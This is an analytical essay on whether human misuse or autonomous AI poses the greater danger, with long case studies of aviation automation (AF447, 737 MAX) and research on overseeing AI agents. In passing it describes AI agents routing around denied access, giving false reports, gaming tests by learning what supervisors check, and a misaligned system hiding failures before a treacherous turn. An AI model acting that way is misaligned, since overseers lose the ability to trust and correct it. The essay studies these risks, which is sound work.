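Some people think both sides of the dispute misplace the danger. A few ruthless owners could use an AI system to ruin everyone else, even if the system had no misaligned goal and they supervised it closely. Firm human control does not make AI safe if the people in control are malicious, reckless or at war, as some are.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, calls such dangers "misuse risks". *Overview of transformative AI misuse risks*, a summary of the group's analysis, includes reckless deployment without adequate safeguards as well as deliberate harm. This breadth makes the view hard to separate from the autonomy view. A company that connects an untested agent to a power grid has acted recklessly, but the agent does the damage. If every reckless decision counts as misuse, people are the main danger by definition, since people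 build and release every AI system. The view adds something new only for cases in which the system does what the person in charge wants.

### The year before AGI

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2024), in *The AI Safety Debate is All Wrong*, argues that people using AI are the main danger. His thought experiment assumes that AI systems won't act for themselves until AGI arrives, perhaps in 2040. (If they start sooner, the argument uses that earlier date instead.) A year before that date, AI is almost as capable as it will be then, but people still control it. Acemoglu argues that if the company in control wants to destroy democracy and enslave people, it can use its AI to do so, and safeguards in the model won't stop the company that owns it. The harm that people fear from AGI would then happen before AGI arrives.

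Corporation X might do this without intending to, simply by enriching its shareholders until inequality was too great for democracy to work. Acemoglu doesn't expect a rival company to restrain it, because competition could make both more ruthless. He proposes stronger institutions to control technology companies and the governments that use AI. He thinks research on giving AI good values misses the point, just as no safety research would have stopped the driver who used a car as a weapon at the white supremacist rally in Charlottesville in 2017.

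The argument is convincing about alignment, which can't protect people from whoever the system obeys. It is less convincing about which danger is greater. If AI would let a company enslave a country a year before T, slightly better AI could presumably do the same for its own ends a year later. The human threat comes first, but that doesn't make it larger. *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, a reply to an article by Acemoglu, similarly argues that the hurricanes climate change contributes to now are no reason to stop worrying about famine in 2100.

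The assumption that AI won't act for itself before AGI also looks wrong now. Companies already let agents work unattended for long stretches, so one could say that T has passed, yet Corporation X didn't enslave anybody in the year before it. There is probably no single T. Autonomy grows gradually, and for some years people will have powerful systems that they control imperfectly, so everyone else will be exposed both to what those people do with the systems and to what the systems do on their own.

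Corporation X also needs staff, some of whom would refuse to help or would tell the newspapers. This protection weakens as AI takes over their work. Kulveit and colleagues worry about replacing soldiers with AI for the same reason.

### Human alignment

The philosopher Michael Huemer, who wrote *I, for One, Welcome Our Robot Overlords* (2025), reached the same ranking in an earlier post, *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?*, partly by arguing that the machines are less dangerous than they seem. He says that killing every human would take a very complicated plan, with a countermeasure for everything people did to survive, and that a programming error is very unlikely to produce such a plan by chance. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, it failed to brake rather than deliberately pursuing her.

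Huemer accepts that a machine with real desires might want to kill people, though he thinks its designers would probably make it benevolent. It would also start from a weak position. A genius in a prison cell doesn't escape just by being cleverer than the guards, and Huemer expects even a perfect chess program to lose to Magnus Carlsen if it starts without a knight.

Some people, by contrast, have already shown that they want to commit mass murder. Huemer thinks humanity is lucky that nuclear weapons are expensive and difficult to make, because if a cheap, widely available technology could wipe out the species, somebody would use it. He concludes that the biggest problem "isn't AI alignment but human alignment".

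The evidence about people is certainly better, partly because people have existed for a long time and superintelligence doesn't exist yet. Familiarity may also make the view that people are the main danger more appealing than it should be. Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined* observes that people who hear that AI could be dangerous instinctively picture misuse, because they find the idea of AI itself going to war with humans comical.

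Huemer's point about programming errors addresses the fear of a freak accident, but not MIRI's fear that training will give a system a goal that it then pursues competently. The prison comparison also assumes guards who want to keep the door shut. Companies make money by connecting AI systems to more and more tools, so they may remove the AI's handicap themselves.

The technology journalist Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, ranks the dangers as Huemer does but gives a weaker reason. Franzen believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten human existence would also be intelligent enough to value it. Readers who accept Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, would need an argument for this.

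### Expertise without autonomy

Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that make plans and understand what they could do with power, but a person can supply both the plans and the understanding. If a system were superhuman at hacking, persuasion and engineering but never decided to do anything, its owner could choose the targets, judge when to act and when to hide, and work out how to respond to opponents. If the owner gained permanent control of the world, everyone else would be as powerless as under a rogue machine.

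Small groups may want to do great harm but lack the skill. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training. After failing to win political power in 1990, its leaders moved from predicting the apocalypse to trying to start it. They ran programmes to develop chemical and biological weapons, and their attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands, far fewer than they had hoped. Nielsen worries that AI "may greatly increase the supply of apocalyptic competence".

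A rough model shows how this could happen. Suppose a group has to get past ten obstacles. Eight of them require expert knowledge. The other two are practical, such as getting hold of restricted materials and avoiding the police, and the group has a 10% chance of getting past each. (All the numbers are invented, and the model treats the obstacles as independent.)

| The group's adviser | Chance at each knowledge obstacle | Chance of passing all ten |
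|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 0.004% |
| A competent AI | 80% | 0.17% |
| An expert AI | 95% | 0.66% |

The AI has the same autonomy in both of the lower rows, almost none. It answers questions, and people decide what to do and do it. Yet the expert AI makes the attack about 170 times more likely to succeed than it would be without help. Requiring a person to approve every step would change nothing, because that person wants the attack to succeed. So limits on autonomy can't be enough for safety.

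Even with the expert AI, the group's chance of success stays below 1%, because advice doesn't overcome the two practical obstacles. If the authorities halved its chance of overcoming each one, its overall chance would fall by three quarters. Nielsen calls this kind of defence the best sceptical response to such scenarios. He expects controls on dangerous equipment, police watching for plots, and defenders' own use of AI to work well in the short term, but over the medium term he doubts that institutions can adapt as fast as AI makes discoveries.

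Developers can also train models to refuse dangerous requests. Nielsen thinks this protection is unstable, because armed forces and open-source developers will not all accept the same limits. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made an openly available model far more helpful with dangerous biology. Refusal training therefore helps only while the group can't get an equally capable model without it.

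### One person, many agents

A group that uses AI as an adviser is limited by how much advice its members can read and act on. Agents remove much of that limit. For a criminal who breaks into computer networks for money, an attempt that costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p* is worth making if a successful break-in would yield more than *c*/*p* on average.

Suppose a ransom attack carried out by hand costs $2,000 of the criminal's time and works 2% of the time. Each success then costs an average of $100,000, so a small clinic that might pay a $20,000 ransom isn't worth attacking. If an AI agent succeeds only 0.5% of the time but costs $10 per attempt, each success costs $2,000, and the clinic becomes a worthwhile target. The criminal can also make many more attempts. One attempt a day by hand brings a success every 50 days on average, while a thousand agents each making one attempt a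 day would bring about five successes a day.

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described attacks of this general kind in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The attackers used software that security specialists had designed to test defences, and ran it on cheap open models or on model access bought from illegal resellers. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen the rise since September. Compared with people working without such tools, the AI agents were faster, searched more exhaustively, learned instantly from failure and cost little to run.

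However, none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, according to the NCSC, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reported that the agency's head, Richard Horne, had made the same point earlier that month. Horne said the risk was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale.

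This is good evidence that people misuse agents, though the size of the rise is uncertain. The NCSC also said that the attacks are noisy and easy to detect, so defenders may notice a larger share of them than of attacks by careful humans. The evidence concerns crime and espionage, from which victims usually recover, and has little bearing on existential catastrophe. The lack of novelty may not last either. In December the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

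The attacks also give the autonomy view some support. In the example of the small group, the advantage came from the AI's capability. Here it came largely from the agents' persistence and low cost, which they would lose if a person had to direct every step. A criminal who reviewed each attempt would again be limited to a few a day. Criminals therefore have the same incentive to stop checking as MIRI's careless trading firm, and theirs is stronger because their victims bear nearly all the losses, so more misuse of AI for profit will lead to more unsupervised agents.

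NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile people, which fits the view that the malice comes from people. But that judgement is about how people use AI, and it doesn't rule out harm from misaligned agents. Agents have also exceeded their instructions without anyone asking them to, as a later section describes.

### Too many commanders or too few

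Acemoglu and Huemer both blame people, but Acemoglu fears that a few companies or governments will control the best AI, while Huemer fears that anyone will be able to get hold of something terrible. Measures against one of these dangers can make the other worse. If governments confine powerful models to a handful of licensed companies, fewer cultists can use them, but those companies gain the control that Acemoglu fears. Letting everyone download the models prevents any single company from dominating, but also makes them available to violent cults like Aum Shinrikyo.

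In a passage quoted in *Mike Huemer on the case for tyranny*, Huemer finds only poor options for protecting societies against cheap weapons of mass destruction. He argues that restrictions have worked so far because there are few such technologies, and that defence generally fails because destroying things is easier and cheaper than protecting them. That leaves constant surveillance of everybody, which would make whoever ran it the person to fear.

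War makes firm human command of AI even more dangerous. A government that expects its rival to gain decisive superiority through AI may decide to sabotage the rival's project or bomb its data centres first. This could happen even if every system involved obeyed orders and the generals were sane, because each side may be right that the other would use the advantage.

### When misuse could cause extinction

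In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes how he and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied whether AI could kill everyone. They concluded that it would be very hard. Firing all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. They found that engineered diseases or extreme warming could conceivably kill everyone, but not by accident.

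In their analysis, an AI would need four things to succeed: extinction as an objective, control of the key physical systems, the ability to conceal what it was doing and persuade people to help, and the ability to carry on without people once society began to collapse.

A group of human fanatics could supply the objective and do some of the concealing. It would struggle with the last requirement, because the survivors would be hiding and the group would depend on the same collapsing economy as its victims. To kill everyone who was left, it would probably need machines that could run and repair themselves without human support. Machines like that could also do so for reasons of their own if their goals were wrong. The best reply to the claim that people are the main danger is therefore that misuse becomes an extinction risk only at roughly the level of capability where loss of control is also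 a threat. According to *AI and Cheap Weapons*, superintelligent AI would give whoever commanded it a dominant advantage over everyone without it, and if nobody could command it, it might disempower or exterminate humanity.

The reply is weaker if the catastrophe is permanent disempowerment. A dictator with obedient AI police only needs to replace the people who might refuse orders, not hunt down the last survivors, and AI far less capable than superintelligence may be enough for that. Making the regime permanent would still be difficult, because dictators die and their heirs quarrel.

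The reply could also fail if AI made a dangerous discovery. Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that there may be a technology that is cheap, easy to make and capable of devastating civilisation. Nobody knows of one, as Nielsen says, but AI might find it centuries earlier than people would have, or find one that people would never have found. Even if that AI were perfectly aligned and locked in a laboratory, the instructions could leak, and people could then follow them without any AI.

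Even where both threats appear at the same level of capability, solving one need not solve the other. Researchers might learn to make AI reliably obedient, which would greatly reduce the risk of a rogue system but also give a tyrant a better weapon. Or governments might keep criminals away from every powerful model while the models pursued the wrong goals. Misuse can also lead to a loss of control. Huemer warns that if people build a superintelligent system with good safety features, they will also have to stop others from deliberately disabling those features. Someone who disabled them to use the system as a weapon might soon lose control of it.

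## What the autopilot comparison shows

All four views depend partly on whether people can stay in charge of a machine that does a job better than they do. Airline crews have done this for decades. An autopilot flies much of a typical journey, and holds height and course more steadily than any pilot could for hours at a stretch. Yet the crew can switch it off at any moment, the captain remains responsible for the flight, and flying is one of the safest ways to travel. So people don't have to give up authority to a machine just because it outperforms them, and anyone who expects them to do so with AI has to explain what makes AI different.

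SE Gyges (2026) makes a wider comparison in *AI Isn’t That Dangerous*. Gyges argues that anyone unhappy with an AI system can turn it off, because people supply its electricity, hardware and maintenance. Gyges thinks so-called rogue AI is really AI that somebody forgot to turn off or wasn't watching, and the proposed remedy is to make people watch it, "like we do with airlines, pharmacists, banks and power plants". Gyges also argues that supervision would get easier as capability grows, because smarter systems are better at working out what people want. Gyges worries instead about AI companies, because their wealth gives them power and their products make surveillance cheap.

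These industries are good examples, but human monitoring alone doesn't make any of them safe. Senior staff at Knight Capital watched its disastrous position grow and still couldn't stop it quickly. The comparison with airlines is useful only to the extent that it explains what the monitoring involves.

### What surrounds an autopilot

An autopilot has a narrow task. In the early hours of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The autopilot held its height and course while a linked system controlled the engines. The two copilots saw something on the weather radar and selected a heading about 12 degrees further left, and the aircraft turned. The autopilot didn't decide to avoid the weather, and it couldn't have decided to go to Lisbon instead. (This was flight AF447, which crashed a few minutes later.)

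Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who studies how people work with machines, explained why this narrowness matters on a Carnegie Council podcast in 2021. She calls a system "automated" if it follows clearly defined rules, as an ordinary thermostat does, and "autonomous" if it has to guess, as a thermostat would if it considered the time of day and whether its owner was wearing a sweater. A wrong guess would do little harm in that case, but it can kill someone when the system is guessing about a pedestrian. By this distinction, an autopilot is automated, while an agent built on a language model is autonomous.

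Before an airliner carries passengers, its manufacturer also has to show a regulator what happens when its systems fail. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the manufacturer classifies each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the class determines how strict the design requirements are. US rules require that pilots be able to counter the failure of an automatic control system without exceptional skill or strength, either by switching the system off or by moving the controls in the normal way.

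The pilots are licensed, regularly checked and work together. Ambrosi (2024), in *Fully autonomous planes could be coming to a flight near you*, calls the autopilot a tool for assisting pilots and gives two examples of what a two-pilot crew can do. In 2023 a FedEx crew avoided a collision with a Southwest airliner in dense fog over Austin. The next year a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight, and its crew landed it safely. Ambrosi leads the largest airline pilots' union, which has an obvious interest in airlines needing more pilots, but the examples are real.

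More human control isn't always safer. When the US Air Force began flying armed drones, it let pilots in trailers thousands of miles away take off and land by hand. Cummings says this was to make them feel needed, since the automation did both jobs much better. The Air Force later automated both jobs and kept people as supervisors. Cummings calls drone operations mature because engineers have had thirty years to learn how they fail.

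Airlines learn this from accidents, and governments spend a lot to find out what happened. Search teams looked for AF447 for almost two years, and in one phase they covered 6,300 square kilometres of the Atlantic without finding anything. They eventually located the wreck 3,900 metres down and recovered the flight recorders, which held about 1,300 kinds of measurement. French investigators went on to make 41 safety recommendations. Supervising AI the way airlines are supervised would take much more than an employee with a dashboard.

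### One pilot or two

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, perhaps as a step towards only one pilot on board. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began a project on smaller crews in 2021. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that the agency had concluded that, with present cockpits, equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated".

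*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), which Dutch and German aerospace researchers produced for EASA, sets out what a sleeping pilot can't do. The most important job is to check the other pilot's decisions, and Rutten and colleagues found no technology that could fully replace this. Another is to notice that a colleague has fallen ill, which took pilots about 90 seconds on average in one simulation. Sensors are less reliable at this than a copilot, who can see closed eyes, sweat or odd movements and ask what is wrong. A pilot who has just woken up may also think poorly for up to 35 minutes. Toilet breaks are another problem, because healthy pilots go about every two hours and the lone pilot has to stay strapped in for longer than that.

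In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) tested how pilots cope without a second person to monitor them. In an Airbus A350 simulator, one pilot flew while the other rested away from the controls. Each shift lasted 150 minutes, and for 15 minutes after waking, the resting pilot wasn't supposed to act or join in decisions. In one scenario the lone pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to. Nobody corrected the mistake until the second pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. Almost all participants were concerned about having nobody to check them, and most found the 15-minute rule hard to follow.

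A related experiment in an A320 simulator had a more reassuring result. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not an emergency had cut short a rest period. But the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started, and few pilots took part. Both experiments measured the effect of a few hours without a colleague, so we can't infer from them what years of flying with less practice would do.

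EASA's conclusion is good evidence that an institution can refuse to delegate more, even when manufacturers want it to. But the refusal is based on current technology, and better technology could change it. Airliners used to carry a flight engineer as well as two pilots, until automation removed the job. So people who think greater capability leads to the handover can also cite the history of the cockpit, where companies proposed removing another person as machines improved, and regulators sometimes agreed.

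### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. She was mainly concerned with industrial plants but took some examples from cockpits. Designers often automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, then leave those operators with whatever the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which usually includes taking over in an emergency.

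Skills fade when people don't use them. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with very few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots one way and then the other. Someone who has spent years watching a machine do this may have become a beginner again. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing lately. Those who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but a supervisor who responds to an alarm has to act without that preparation. Emergencies are unusual almost by definition, so they call for more skill than the ordinary work did. Bainbridge worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned by running plants by hand, which the next generation would never have.

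People are bad at watching for rare events. Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people can't do it effectively for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect these events instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators write readings in a log to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

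If a machine has worked well for a long time, people also stop checking it properly. This is automation complacency. It doesn't necessarily make a better machine more dangerous than a worse one. Suppose that a system fails *f* times in 100,000 hours and its supervisor catches a share *d* of the failures, so that *f*(1 − *d*) get through. With invented numbers:

| System | Failures | Share caught | Failures that get through |
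|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 1,000 | 90% | 100 |
| Good | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Excellent | 10 | 0% | 10 |

The excellent system fails a hundred times less often than the clumsy one but is only ten times safer, because its supervisor has stopped paying attention. That is still a large improvement, and an airline would be right to take it. The danger is that people respond to the good record by giving the system more authority. If each failure then does ten times as much damage, the expected harm returns to the clumsy system's level.

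Bainbridge considered another irony more serious. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions, which she called "an impossible task". The computer works faster and takes more factors into account, so nobody can follow its reasoning as it happens, and the operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. But if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it may not be good enough to tell which are acceptable.

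People can sometimes catch the mistakes of a system that outperforms them. A pilot who can't calculate a flight path as well as the computer can still see that the aircraft is heading for a mountain. This depends on bad results being easy to recognise, and in flying many of them are.

Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift or practise in a simulator, and that machine failures be made obvious. Where people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, she argued, the computer should decide by methods and at a speed that they can follow, even if this is less efficient. MIRI's careless trading firm would dislike that advice, because it gives up some capability to keep supervision. For failures that happen within seconds, Bainbridge said that nobody should build the plant if no automatic response is reliable enough and the consequences of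 failure are unacceptable.

### Air France 447

At 2:10:05 on the night of the AF447 crash, the aircraft's airspeed readings became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked its speed probes. The autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended. A copilot took the controls and raised the nose. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed until it stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, and all 228 people on board died.

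Very little was wrong with the aircraft. The ice affected the speed readings for about a minute at most, and the engines and controls worked all the way down. To recover from the stall, the copilots had to lower the nose, but they never identified it as a stall. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither of them mentioned it. The warning then stopped, although the stall was getting worse, because the software ignored the measurements behind it when the measured speed was below 60 knots. When a copilot later correctly lowered the nose, the measurements became valid again and the warning came back. The captain had been resting and returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.

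According to the NTSB, French investigators concluded that the failure messages on the cockpit display didn't help the crew identify the problem quickly. The copilots also had no high-altitude training in flying by hand or dealing with unreliable speed readings. This is close to what Bainbridge described. The automation handled the easy part of the flight and returned control at the hardest moment, to people who had to work out what was happening from scratch. But the case isn't clear evidence that skills decay, because the copilots, like the next generation Bainbridge worried about, may never have had the skills they needed.

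The accident also shows how slowly a good safety system can fix a known problem. The industry knew that these probes could ice up. EASA had reviewed earlier cases and decided not to require a replacement, but Airbus and Air France had chosen to fit a different model. Air France modified its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, the day before AF447 took off.

### The 737 MAX

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX involved software that worked only when the autopilot was off. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these engines tended to push the nose up when it was already high. So Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could move part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS acted on readings from a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control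 wheel, but if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

On 29 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta was wrong by about 20 degrees. Over six minutes, the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew fully countered all but the last few of these movements, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight and landed safely after using two cutout switches to disconnect the motor that moved the tail.

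After the accident, the US regulator told pilots to use those switches and leave them off. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew with a faulty sensor reading apparently used them. But MCAS had already moved the tail, so the pilots had to keep pulling hard to stay level. Data from the last half-minute suggest they turned the motor back on. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died. According to Flightradar24, a flight-tracking service, the MAX then stayed grounded worldwide for 20 months.

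Before the aircraft entered service, Boeing classified this type of failure as "major", a less serious class than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and respond at once. It tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would. But it didn't simulate the faulty sensor, which would also have set off a stall warning and messages that the speed and height readings disagreed. The NTSB found that the three crews who faced all of this together each responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

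Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, which the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces. Relying on one sensor had met every certification requirement. The flight manuals and training gave pilots no guidance on MCAS, and the alert for disagreement between the two sensors didn't work. The crew who landed safely didn't record that they had used the cutout procedure, so the next crew couldn't learn what had saved the aircraft.

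Investigators disagreed about the Ethiopian crash. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS alone and called the situation unrecoverable. According to FlightGlobal, the NTSB replied that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures that existed at the time. Both may be partly right. The crew might have saved the aircraft, but a safety case is weak if it relies on pilots finding the right procedure while several alarms sound and they are pulling hard on the controls, even if the procedure works.

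People who think unsupervised authority is the main danger can cite the 737 MAX as well as Knight Capital. MCAS had almost no capability. It contributed to 346 deaths because Boeing let it move the tail based on data from one sensor and overestimated how well people would supervise it.

### Testing the comparison on AI

These accidents suggest five conditions for supervision to work. Airliners usually meet all of them, but in each of the three crashes at least one failed.

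| Condition | AI agents today | A system more capable than its overseers |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor understands the task | Often, if the supervisor is an expert | Only in part |
| Failures are recognisable | Sometimes | Less often, and perhaps least for the worst ones |
| There is time to act | Usually, if the work can wait | Only if people build in delays |
| The override works | Usually, but it doesn't undo past actions | Unknown |
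| The machine doesn't adapt to the supervisor | Only partly met | Probably not met |

Pilots learn to fly before they supervise an autopilot, but nobody needs a licence to supervise an AI agent, and many people delegate a task because they can't do it themselves. Even Lee, who recommends supervising agents like employees, approved commands without understanding them. An experienced programmer who reviews an agent's code is more like a pilot. Supervising a system more capable than its overseers is again Bainbridge's impossible task, except where a result is easier to check than to produce, as a mathematical proof is.

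Pilots oversee airliners without understanding every part of them, which is a good reply to critics who think human oversight of complex machines is already hopeless. Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen, for example, argue in Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) that no single person can understand all of a system's sensors, data and software, let alone intervene usefully. But a pilot has to know only what the aircraft should be doing and what to do when it isn't. That is much less to learn, though AF447 shows that people can lack even that knowledge.

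Whether the supervisor can recognise a failure depends on the work. A pilot can compare one instrument with another or look out of the window. If an agent writes a program that won't run, its user finds out immediately, but the user may not notice a false report, which can read just as well as a true one. Bainbridge noticed that automatic controls in factories could also hide a fault, by compensating for it until it was too late to fix. A more capable AI system would make fewer of the mistakes that its overseers can spot, so they would miss a larger share of the mistakes it still made. A misaligned system preparing for a treacherous turn would have a reason to avoid any failure they could see.

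AI agents are often easier to stop than aircraft, which someone has to keep flying when the autopilot disconnects. Bainbridge proposed automatically shutting down processes that can be stopped with little loss, and a company can usually pause a coding agent for an afternoon without much harm. But pausing doesn't help with decisions that can't wait, and it helps less as people come to depend on AI. Speed also makes supervision harder. The AF447 crew had four minutes and 23 seconds. MIRI's imagined scientists, who think ten thousand times as fast as people, could do the equivalent of a month's thinking in that time. People could supervise them only by making them wait for approval or by setting limits in advance.

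Gyges is most confident about the override. Today a company can stop an agent's program and cancel its passwords, but that doesn't recall the emails the agent has sent or recover the money it has spent. The Ethiopian pilots had a similar problem, because disconnecting the motor kept MCAS from moving the tail any further but left the tail where MCAS had put it.

Gyges would start to worry about an AI that could get its own electricity, spare parts and guarded warehouse. That threshold seems too high, because an AI with money could rent computers from people who already have all three. The history of autopilots has no bearing on whether a very capable system could get the money and hide what it was doing, which is the old disagreement about superintelligence.

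The last condition separates AI most clearly from an autopilot. MCAS kept pushing the nose down, but always by the same rule. It could not detect that the pilots were resisting it or try something else, so two switches were enough to disable it. Predictability also makes certification possible, since software should behave the same way in the air as in a simulator if the inputs are the same. An AI agent is already less predictable. If someone refuses it access to a file, it may look for another way to finish the job, and developers have trained its model to produce answers that people like. A more capable system might pass every test because it has worked out what its supervisors check and when.

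Gyges would say that training has worked, and that AI systems now mostly do what people tell them. If that's right, a system that adapts to its supervisor might be like a good copilot, who learns a captain's habits and becomes more helpful. But then safety depends on what the system is trying to do. Nobody has to ask what an autopilot is trying to do, so regulators' methods for certifying autopilots wouldn't test for it.

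### Authority on paper and in practice

Aviation shows that people can keep authority over a machine that outperforms them at an important task, profitably and for decades. This supports the autonomy view, because regulators and airlines, rather than the quality of the autopilots, determined how much authority autopilots received, and EASA was able to say no. But the example refutes only the strongest form of the opposing claim, that capability always leads to a handover. The manufacturers' proposals fit well with a weaker form, that capability creates steady pressure for one.

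The effects of granting permission are better evidence for the other side. Pilots get less practice and pay less attention because autopilots are good. The copilots of AF447 had full authority over the aircraft for more than four minutes but couldn't use it. A law that keeps a person in charge of an AI system might preserve only that kind of authority unless it also required training, practice and enough time to think.

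The comparison can't settle whether people could supervise a superintelligence. An autopilot is better than people at one narrow job, and it has no plans, no understanding of the crew and no use for more power. Someone who thinks superintelligence is the main danger can accept all the evidence from aviation and still expect supervision to fail, because they are worried about abilities that autopilots lack.

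The airline safety record also took many crashes to achieve. After each one, investigators found out what went wrong, and manufacturers, airlines and regulators made changes. A crash could kill hundreds of people, but there were always others left to investigate it and learn from it. Nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe in this way, so supervision would have to work on what MIRI calls the first critical try.

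## Whether people can supervise systems more capable than themselves

If people could reliably supervise any AI system, however capable, they could build a superintelligence and stop it whenever it went wrong. It would become dangerous only if somebody let it act unsupervised, so the choice to delegate would matter most, as the autonomy view holds. But if supervision stopped working once a system was far enough ahead of its supervisors, putting a person in charge would protect nobody, and the decision that mattered would be whether to build the system at all.

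Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, follow the International AI Safety Report in distinguishing active from passive loss of control. In active loss of control, an AI system undermines the people supervising it. In passive loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight, which can happen even with a system no more capable than its supervisor if the supervisor is bored or rushed. An attentive supervisor can also fail with a system that isn't resisting, because the work is too hard to judge. Better working conditions might relieve boredom, but they wouldn't help a supervisor who can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

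### How supervising wears people out

Mitchell and Ghosh argued in 2025 against building fully autonomous agents, and have since become doubtful about supervising less autonomous ones. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that using agents for a long time weakens the abilities people need to supervise them.

Someone using an agent has a job to finish, but must also approve the agent's actions, judge whether they are safe and foresee their possible consequences. Nearly all the requests for approval are harmless, so the user gets into the habit of saying yes, a problem known as approval fatigue. Reading the agent's record of its work instead is difficult, because an agent produces plans, reasoning, commands and messages to other programs faster than anyone can read them. The user gradually loses what psychologists call situation awareness, an understanding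 of what the system is doing and what is likely to happen next. Bainbridge saw the same problem in automated plants.

Mitchell and colleagues add a problem that Bainbridge's plants didn't have. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback and judge agents partly by whether users approve of them. A tired user might accept a plan because it reads well, even if an alert user would refuse it for its weak reasoning. If the developer counts the tired user's approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Users are then even less likely to check carefully, so the next round of feedback is worse, even if nobody intends this.

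The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues don't measure it in a real product. A developer could also weaken it, as they recommend, by comparing approvals with an independent check of the work's quality. They have better evidence for the other parts of their argument.

### Evidence from clinics and offices

Medicine has some of the best data on this kind of fatigue because software has been interrupting doctors with warnings for years. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The clinicians received more than 1.2 million reminders, for example to offer a patient a vaccine, and the typical clinician accepted about 19% of them. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely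 to accept any given one. If that pattern held for three additional reminders, acceptance would fall to about a third of its original level (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). Acceptance also fell by 10% when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient rose by five percentage points.

Clinicians who saw more patients weren't less likely to accept reminders, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time. Acceptance seems to fall when clinicians get too many reminders at once or too many repeats, and designers can reduce both. The comparison with agents is loose, because a tired clinician ignores a warning while a tired user approves an action, and because ignoring a pointless reminder may be the right decision.

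Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, directly studied how people supervise agents. They ran three experiments with twelve people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent browsed the web and displayed every step it took. In one task in the first experiment, it had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the users noticed. Another user decided "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent wasn't on the official website.

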